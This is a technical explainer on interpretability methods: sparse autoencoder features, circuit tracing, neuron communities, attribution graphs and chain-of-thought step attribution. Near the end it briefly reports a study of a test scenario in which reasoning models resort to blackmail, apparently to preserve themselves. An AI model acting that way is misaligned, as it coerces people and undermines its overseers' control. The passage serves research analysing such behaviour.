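This procedure can select a feature for the word "wait" as easily as one for reasoning, because worked solutions contain both. The dataset also affected the result. For the same model and layer, the top 100 features from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions shared only 11 to 32.

#### Inserting tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted a few of these into 500 non-reasoning texts and compared the feature's activation with that on 500 unaltered ones. Their methods included placing the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text and replacing other words with them. They classified each feature by the method that raised its activation most. A rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations counted as a large effect, 0.5 to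 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small.

The share of candidates that showed at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90% across the 14 main configurations, and from 43% to 96% across all 22. The table covers 20 of these. The other two repeated one configuration with different ways of ranking the features.

| Model | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
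| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The evidence that a few tokens are enough is strong for Gemma 3 4B but much weaker for the Gemma 2 models, where nearly all the effects were small or medium. Means can also overstate how completely the insertions reproduce the activations on reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap in medians.

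#### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidate features showed no meaningful effect. For up to 20 of these in each configuration, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detected and then write two kinds of counterexample to its link with reasoning. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the guess and activated the feature to at least half its maximum on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had strongly activated the feature, where the paraphrase brought activation below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

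None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on sentences that combined "I", words such as "first" and "next", and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It was highly active on a description of stocking a break room with coffee but inactive on a plain solution to a problem about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives away 4.

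The test is strict, since six counterexamples are enough to reject a feature, however well it does on other texts. Some of the paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning along with the wording. One original describes how the writer decided which trends in AI research to mention, while its paraphrase just states the trends. A feature that tracked deliberation should be inactive on that paraphrase. The short texts may also favour features for local wording, as 64 tokens leave little room for an argument. The counterexamples are good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a name for these features, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated to reasoning.

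#### Why sparsity could favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They model the activations on reasoning text as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ represents the many ways to express the same reasoning. Its average squared length is 1, spread evenly over $m$ other directions.

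With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single coordinate, so it keeps $a-\lambda/2$. The reasoning part has $m$ coordinates with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{m}$, and most of them fall below the cutoff when $m$ is large. The theorem says that the expected squared length recovered from the reasoning part is at most

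$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

For example, if $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its size. If the reasoning part is spread over 100 directions, the code recovers at most 5.4% of its squared length, and with 400 directions it recovers less than 0.01%.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If it had one, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it doesn't show that real models represent reasoning in this scattered way. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

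#### Steering, and what the paper doesn't claim

A small final test strengthened each of the top three features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B by adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. None of the three improved accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) or graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Feature strengthened | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
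| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but two of the features cut GPQA accuracy sharply. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drops don't show that the features carry out reasoning, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction might disrupt a model. Comparing the features with random vectors of the same size would help settle this.

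Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in activation between two sets of texts is a hypothesis about what a feature means, and that it needs further tests. They don't claim that SAEs can't represent reasoning. They allow that a feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features or represented in a way that no single direction captures. They also accept that features can be useful for steering a model even when their names are wrong.

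### When learned features are worth using

SAE features are still easier to interpret than single neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features on average. Most features also didn't closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

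One feature in Claude responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it was also active on division by zero and other bugs. When researchers strengthened the feature on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. They chose this feature because it was interesting, so it isn't representative of the millions of others, but few features have such varied evidence for what they respond to.

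Features can also reveal intermediate steps that a list of input words would not show. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude had to continue with a word such as "sad" or "happy". The two features that did most to favour "sad" were one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness, which the prompt doesn't mention. If the features had been ranked by activation instead of effect, the second and third would have been one for "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone". Researchers also link features across layers into circuits.

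For a concept the analyst can already name, simpler methods usually do better than SAEs. Chanin and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs did worse at detecting known concepts than linear classifiers, even when the classifiers had very few training examples. In another, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at both detecting and steering concepts. Someone who wants to know whether service affects a restaurant's predicted rating should edit the reviews or train a classifier.

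But no one can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE trained on the same restaurant model might have a feature that is active on prices, which aren't among CEBaB's four aspects. Many of the faults above do less harm when features are used to find concepts to test. A "US city" feature that misses New York can still lead the analyst to test whether the model treats US cities differently, and that test can use edited texts without using the feature again. However, failing to find a price feature doesn't show that the model ignores prices.

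### Checks before naming a feature

Suppose a feature in the film-review classifier is highly active on "3 out of 10" and has the automatic label "low numerical rating". Each of the following checks could show that the label is wrong.

1. Read examples from the whole range of activations. Strong activations usually fit a label better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. If the rating feature is moderately active on "9 out of 10", it may represent ratings in general.

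2. Put the suspected cue into unrelated text. "We waited 3 minutes for 10 tickets" contains both numbers but no rating. If the feature is just as active there, it probably responds to the numerals. The test should include phrases as well as single tokens, since "out of" may be the trigger.

3. Express the same thing in other words. The feature should be active on "three stars out of ten" and "I'd give it a 3" if it represents low scores. The analyst should report the share of rewordings that activate it and look for a more specific feature that is active on the ones it misses, which would suggest absorption.

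4. Switch the feature off and measure the output. Activating texts show when a feature is active, not what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted from the decoder's weights alone which output tokens a feature should favour. They then set such features to zero on text that activated them. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the predicted token's logit more than removing another feature of matched size from the same position. They tested only features linked to a coherent set of tokens. Others may work by changing which words the next layer attends to, so a feature with no clear output token may still matter.

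5. Don't treat a good label as evidence of influence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between their interpretability and how well their features steered a model. That means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

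6. Look for the feature in other SAEs, ideally with another seed and another dictionary size. If a larger SAE divides it into "low score out of ten" and "few stars", the analyst can treat the two as a group. If nothing similar appears under another seed, the analyst should describe the feature as a product of that training run and avoid building a general claim on it.

7. Try a simpler rule. If a search for a digit from 1 to 4 followed by "out of 10" predicts the feature's activations as well as the label does, including on the reworded reviews, the rule is the better description. "Low rating" would then be too broad a name, and anyone who switched the feature off to remove the classifier's shortcut would leave "three stars" untouched.

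## Choose which parts of the network to trace

A feature that is active on "3 out of 10" shows that a model has registered a low rating, but not which parts of the network read the rating or turned it into the answer "negative". To find those parts, an analyst looks for a circuit, and must first decide what size of part to trace.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Most layers have several *attention heads*, which move information from one token's list to another's. Each layer also has one *MLP block*, which works on each token separately. It expands the token's list into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every number, and mixes the results into an update to the residual stream. A *neuron* is one number in that longer list.

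Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 208 heads, 26 MLP blocks and 239,616 neurons. Tracing neurons instead of heads and blocks multiplies the number of units by about a thousand and leaves out the attention heads.

### How to find a circuit

1. Take a *clean* input and write an *altered* one that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. For the film review, the altered version could end "9 out of 10".
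2. Run the model on both and record the activations of every part.
3. Run the clean input again, but replace one part's activation with its value from the altered run. This is *patching*. If the answer moves towards "positive", the part probably carries information about the rating.
4. Score every part this way and keep those above a cutoff. They form the circuit.
5. Remove the circuit and check that the model gets worse at the task. If it gets much worse than after losing a random set of parts, the circuit is *necessary*.

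Patching takes a separate run for each part, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so most researchers estimate the scores. If $a_c(x)$ is the activation of part $c$ on the clean input, $a_c(x')$ its activation on the altered input, and $L$ the log-probability of the correct answer, the estimate is

$$\hat e_c=\bigl(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}.$$

One gradient calculation then scores every part at once. A method called EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does. Another method, RelP, treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it calculates the gradient, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

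### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A circuit can be necessary for a task and still explain it poorly. Removing a model's first layer would probably ruin its arithmetic, but it would ruin everything else too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also measured whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether removing them hurts that task more than other tasks.

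They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing a sentence with the correct one of two names
- reading an object's colour from a passage and choosing the matching letter
- answering easy multiple-choice science questions
- answering hard ones.

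The study ran the same procedure twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with neurons. For each task, it found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of units, then built the task's circuit from every unit that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. It then set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

*Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, then

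$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If the top 10% of units were chosen at random for each circuit, each unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits. None would appear in half of them, so reuse would be zero for units of either size. Having fewer units therefore doesn't by itself produce high reuse.

The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a model loses on a task when that task's circuit is missing, minus the average accuracy it loses on the same task when another task's circuit is missing. If the model loses 60 points without the task's own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's, the gap is 2 points.

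| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but aren't specific to a task, while neurons are task-specific but barely recur. The result held when Li and Subramani replaced the missing units with their average activations instead of zeros. The tasks all had short answers, so circuits for longer reasoning could behave differently.

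### How each unit misleads by itself

Suppose an analyst traces only attention heads and MLP blocks on the science questions. The same parts appear in example after example, and removing them makes accuracy collapse. Removing the circuit for another task would have done about as much damage, so the collapse is weak evidence that these parts are the model's mechanism for answering science questions, though the analyst could easily conclude that they are.

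MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24 parts, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must share most of their parts. Llama 3.2 3B has many more heads, but 17 parts still appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

One of the three shared heads attends to whatever matters for the task. On addition problems, 34% of its attention went to the digits, and on the task with two names, 47% went to the names. Someone who studied only one of these tasks might have labelled the head an arithmetic head or a name head.

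Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the parts that one circuit had and the other lacked. Removing these parts from addition's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing such parts reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

An analyst who traces only neurons could make the opposite mistake. The neurons in a task's circuit seem specific to that task, but they make up only about 4% of the neurons credited in a typical example. In the task with two names, removing the circuit's neurons left accuracy unchanged. A related test on Gemma 2 2B, which used SAE features instead of neurons, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features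 greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

A task may still have a common mechanism when reuse is low. Reuse counts every neuron equally, and the top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 per example, many of which may hardly matter. Across the five models, removing the few recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. A small set of shared neurons could therefore account for much of the performance on a task, while thousands of minor contributors vary between examples.

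### The scoring method matters too

Changing the scoring method can change the circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same examples. They also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks.

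The methods also gave different results for necessity. Removing an EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy more than removing a random set did, and the extra loss was 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP, it was 11%. Some of this difference may come from the random sets, because the EAP-IG circuits in some models contained most of the MLP blocks, leaving too few for a random set of the same composition. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use random sets.

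The exact set of heads or neurons in a circuit is therefore much less certain than the general contrast between the units, which appears with both methods. An analyst who reports a list of parts should name the scoring method and check the list with a second method.

### Features as circuit units

SAE features are meant to represent more specific things than whole blocks and to be easier to interpret than neurons, so one might expect them to both recur and be specific. Li and Subramani tested this only on Gemma 2 2B, which has public SAEs for every layer. The specificity gaps below are percentages of each task's original accuracy.

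| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average size of a task's circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons. They had higher average reuse, mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Necessity was similar for features and neurons on every task, even though the feature circuits had about a tenth as many units.

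The selection rule explains part of that difference in size. A feature could receive a score only if its activation differed between the clean and altered inputs, which left 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example. The top 10% was therefore at most about 3,100 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons. The comparison shows that a few hundred features can match the larger neuron circuits, but it does not show that the best few hundred neurons would do worse.

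### The case that neurons are enough

Tracing neurons requires no second model and introduces no reconstruction error. Most researchers still avoided them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons also used the wrong numbers. Those comparisons treated each number in an MLP block's output as a neuron, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block, just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each activation separately, which favors storing meaningful information in single activations, but the block's output mixes them all together.

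They tested this on subject-verb agreement with Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they found circuits with 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

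where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced by its average activation. A circuit that reproduces the model's preference scores 1. They also calculated the same ratio with the circuit removed and everything else kept, which should be near 0.

Circuits made from activations inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the blocks' outputs. With RelP scoring, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, roughly matching SAE features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units here, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

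Differences in design may explain why this result seems to conflict with the low reuse in the previous experiment. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over many sentences of one pattern and kept the neurons with the highest averages. Such a circuit can work well even if each sentence also involves many other neurons. Their task was also narrower, covering a few sentence patterns rather than science questions.

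They then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also altered the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

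These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the expected way. They are weaker evidence that the six groups fully explain the answer, because people selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and left out 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons found without a task

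Neurons might recur more clearly if the analyst didn't choose the tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million prompts for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then divided the network into groups, or *communities*, of up to 128 neurons.

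A community counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests in the same set of layers. Removing the community had to change the model's prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also had to change it substantially. Removing only the neurons outside the community had to leave it almost unchanged. In the last two tests, the researchers always kept a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.

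One community has six neurons across six layers and favours, after "an", words that start with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four of the generally influential ones gave a median of 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons hardly changed the prediction, because the others compensated. An analyst who tested them one at a time would have found no mechanism for "an", as with the lawyer in Palm Coast. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

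The communities explained the contributions of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers for 8.7% and at least twelve for 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and communities with randomly swapped members explained 2.9%, so some of the coverage probably doesn't depend on the exact grouping.

The other 90% of prompts may rely on larger groups, or the search may have missed the right ones. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, so it couldn't find a mechanism that reads two numbers at their own positions and adds them later. A language model labeled a large sample of the communities, placing 42% under common phrases and only 4% under retrieval and computation. For now, the method gives stronger support for neurons as units of grammar and phrasing than as units of reasoning.

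### Where learned features do better

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons directly with transcoder features. A *transcoder* is like an SAE, except that it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input rather than to reconstruct its input.

Features were better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. The feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never was. Features were also easier to interpret across their full range of activations, though neurons were about as clear when highly active.

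The researchers replaced MLP blocks in Gemma 3 4B with either a transcoder or only the most active neurons plus a small trained correction. The transcoder reproduced the blocks' outputs more closely, but the neurons kept next-token predictions closer to the original model's. The neurons did badly without the correction, so this isn't quite a comparison between a transcoder and untouched neurons.

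In later layers, transcoder features and neurons are often the same thing. Across 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features whose weights closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6–37% of all features but 58–83% of feature activations. These features also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different seed, whereas other features varied more.

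Neurons are therefore a sensible first choice for late layers, especially when no good SAE or transcoder exists for the model. Features are worth the extra training when the question concerns a specific phrase, the early layers, or activations that aren't very strong.

### Attribution graphs

A list of important parts doesn't show how they affect one another. An *attribution graph* adds the connections for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build a simple form of it:

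1. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The combined model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on this prompt.
2. Draw a node for each input token, active feature, error term and output token of interest.
3. Calculate how strongly each node directly affects each later one, from the gradient and the size of the earlier node's contribution.
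4. Remove the weak nodes and connections.

For the film review, such a graph might connect "3 out of 10" to a feature for low ratings, and that feature to "negative". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that these graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. One reason they are only partial is that their error terms have no interpretation. Another is that a graph that treats attention patterns as fixed can't show why a head attended to the rating. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of those patterns in terms of features.

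### Features near the cutoff

Researchers also build attribution graphs between SAEs in neighbouring layers. A reader might use one to predict how switching off a feature will affect the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) shows that these predictions can fail with TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features for each token, and the scores on one token are 5.0 for "film review", 3.0 for "low score out of ten" and 2.9 for "few stars". Switching off an earlier feature lowers the 3.0 to 2.8 and leaves the other scores unchanged. "Few stars" now has the second-highest score, so its activation jumps from zero to 2.9, and the activation of "low score out of ten" falls from 3.0 to zero. A standard attribution graph predicts that the activation of "low score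 out of ten" falls only to 2.8.

Karl Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair from neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next SAE selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature activations.

The proposed correction, a *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, including the unselected ones, and then selects the top $k$ again. On the main pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. With ReLU SAEs, which don't use top-$k$ selection, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The selection rule therefore causes most of the problem. It isn't clear how far this result applies to the transcoder graphs described above.

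The cutoff also affects comparisons between training runs. Karl Li expressed the features of one SAE as combinations of features from another SAE trained with a different seed. This reconstructed 85% of the first SAE's graph when all of the second SAE's features were available, but 47% when only those above the cutoff were. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff, so two graphs can look more different than the underlying SAEs are.

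The margin graph predicted the features much better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's output less accurately. Karl Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model and measured how well they predicted the intervention's effect on subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

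In the example above, the SAE's description switches from "low score out of ten" to "few stars" although the model's activations hardly change. Translated back into activations, this switch is larger than the real change. In the real model, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess. The test kept that part fixed, so the exaggerated change reached the output. This is only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that an accurate list of the features an intervention turns on or off can still give a wrong idea of its effect on the answer. Rerunning the model with the feature switched off directly measures both the changes in other features and the effect on the answer, and on a data-centre GPU it was also faster than building the margin graph.

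## Divide a written chain of reasoning into steps

Before answering, many current models write a *chain of thought* that can run to thousands of tokens. Any part of this text can receive credit for the answer, as the model's own earlier tokens did in Nguyen's experiment. An analyst can divide the chain into tokens, sentences or longer steps.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) divided each chain of reasoning into sentences. A sentence usually expresses one step in an argument, whereas a token rarely means much alone and a paragraph may combine several steps. There are also far fewer sentences than tokens to score. The chains they studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

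They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten hard problems from the MATH dataset, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and had GPT-4o label every sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, checking or backtracking. They then scored the sentences in three ways.

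### Resampling from a sentence

The first method cuts the chain just before a sentence and has the model write 100 new continuations, each ending in an answer. It does the same from just after the sentence. Often the model writes much the same sentence again, which doesn't show what would have happened without it. The method therefore keeps only those continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, according to a model that measures similarity between sentences. If $A$ is the answer when sentence $S$ stays and $A'$ is the answer when a different sentence $T$ takes its place, the importance of $S$ is

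$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\,\|\,P(A)\bigr).$$

Planning and backtracking sentences influenced the answer most, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. On the same solutions, this method ranked calculations highest. The answer may require a calculation that an earlier plan made almost certain. The method gives the plan no credit, because a model forced to answer right after the plan hasn't done the calculation yet.

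In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. It then wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. That planning sentence had the highest importance in the solution when measured by resampling, but forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance.

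### Attention to a sentence

The second method measures how much attention each sentence gets from those at least four sentences later. It does this for each attention head, averaging the head's weights over all the tokens in a pair of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads that concentrate on a few sentences *receiver heads*. These heads attend mostly to planning, backtracking and checking sentences.

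Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing other heads, but the difference was small when the researchers removed 256 of the model's 1,920 heads. When they removed 512, accuracy fell from 64% to 28% if the heads were the strongest receiver heads and to 37% if they were mostly random heads from the same layers.

The third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change at every later token. This estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

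The three methods agree only loosely. Resampling and attention-blocking scores for pairs of sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Receiver-head scores correlated at 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling. The correlations were positive in nearly all 20 solutions, so the agreement is probably real, but an analyst who switched methods would get a very different ranking. Checking sentences, for example, receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the answer when resampled. Each method also has a weakness. Resampling is noisy when few continuations differ from the original, attention scores depend partly on a sentence's position, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

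### AttriCoT

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the chain. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose AttriCoT, a method that takes less compute and generates no new text.

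AttriCoT accepts any units the analyst chooses and can also divide the question and the final answer. In its experiments, AttriCoT cuts each chain at its blank lines and merges neighbouring steps if there are more than 100.

1. Remove one unit and keep the rest of the text. Repeat this for every unit.
2. Run the model over each shortened text and record the average log-probability of the tokens in every remaining unit of the output, exactly as the model first wrote it.
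3. For each output unit $t$, fit a linear equation that predicts this log-probability from which earlier units are present:

$$\ell_t=\gamma_t+\sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,x_s+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,y_\tau.$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 if unit $s$ of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and $y_\tau$ is defined the same way for earlier units of the output. The coefficients are the attribution scores. Wei and colleagues call the equations together a structural causal model, in which each unit depends only on those before it.

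If each run removes only one unit, the equations fit the measurements exactly, and each coefficient is that unit's ablation score. A linear model is useful only if some runs remove several units. A second version of AttriCoT doubles the number of runs by adding ones that each remove a random pair, and this improved the results very little. But with 100 units, the extra runs cover only about 2% of the possible pairs, so if two steps state the same fact, usually no run would remove both.

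The method in *Thought Anchors* closest to AttriCoT blocks attention and measures the change in the model's predictions for all possible tokens, while AttriCoT considers only the tokens the model wrote. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on the same units, using four models and five sets of problems. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. Its lead over the stronger version of the *Thought Anchors* method was 3% to 19% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at most 4% on logic puzzles.

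The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to calculate its scores. Both methods did much better than asking a language model to list the most important earlier steps. The comparison used the same units throughout, so it doesn't show whether sentences or longer steps work better.

### Why deletion and resampling disagree

In the base-16 problem, the same sentence can seem unimportant under one method and decisive under the other. Two sentences after proposing the decimal conversion, the model repeats the plan, writing that it can expand the number "to convert" it to decimal. The probabilities below are invented.

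Suppose an analyst deletes the first planning sentence and keeps everything else. The later sentence still states the plan, and the working still leads to 19. The probability of answering 19 falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, so its logarithm changes by 0.01.

Now suppose the analyst resamples from the same point. With the planning sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations answer 19 and the rest answer 20. When the model writes something different there, only 40 answer 19. The importance is

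$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}\approx 0.38.$$

Deleting the plan leaves the repetition in place, while resampling removes the repetition and everything else that followed from the plan. For a calculation, deletion can instead show the larger effect. If the model would work out 6 × 65,536 in nearly every continuation, resampling gives the sentence containing that calculation almost no importance. Deleting the sentence could still make the next sum much less probable, because that sum uses the product.

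Resampling has a related problem, since the model may return to the same idea later in a new continuation. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) counts how many times it takes to resample before an idea stops returning, and calls this the idea's *resilience*. It calculates importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

They applied this to a test scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Ordinary resampling gave all types of sentence similar importance. The stricter measure ranked planning sentences highest, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and disappeared after one to four attempts. However, many continuations that never return to a plan for blackmail may lack one because the model had already turned towards another course of action, so the measure probably overstates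 the effect of planning sentences.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | The text so far | What would the model answer if it stopped here? |
| Resampling | The text before the sentence | Would the answer differ if the model had written something else here? |
| Resampling until the idea stays away | The text before the sentence | Would the answer differ if the idea never came up again? |
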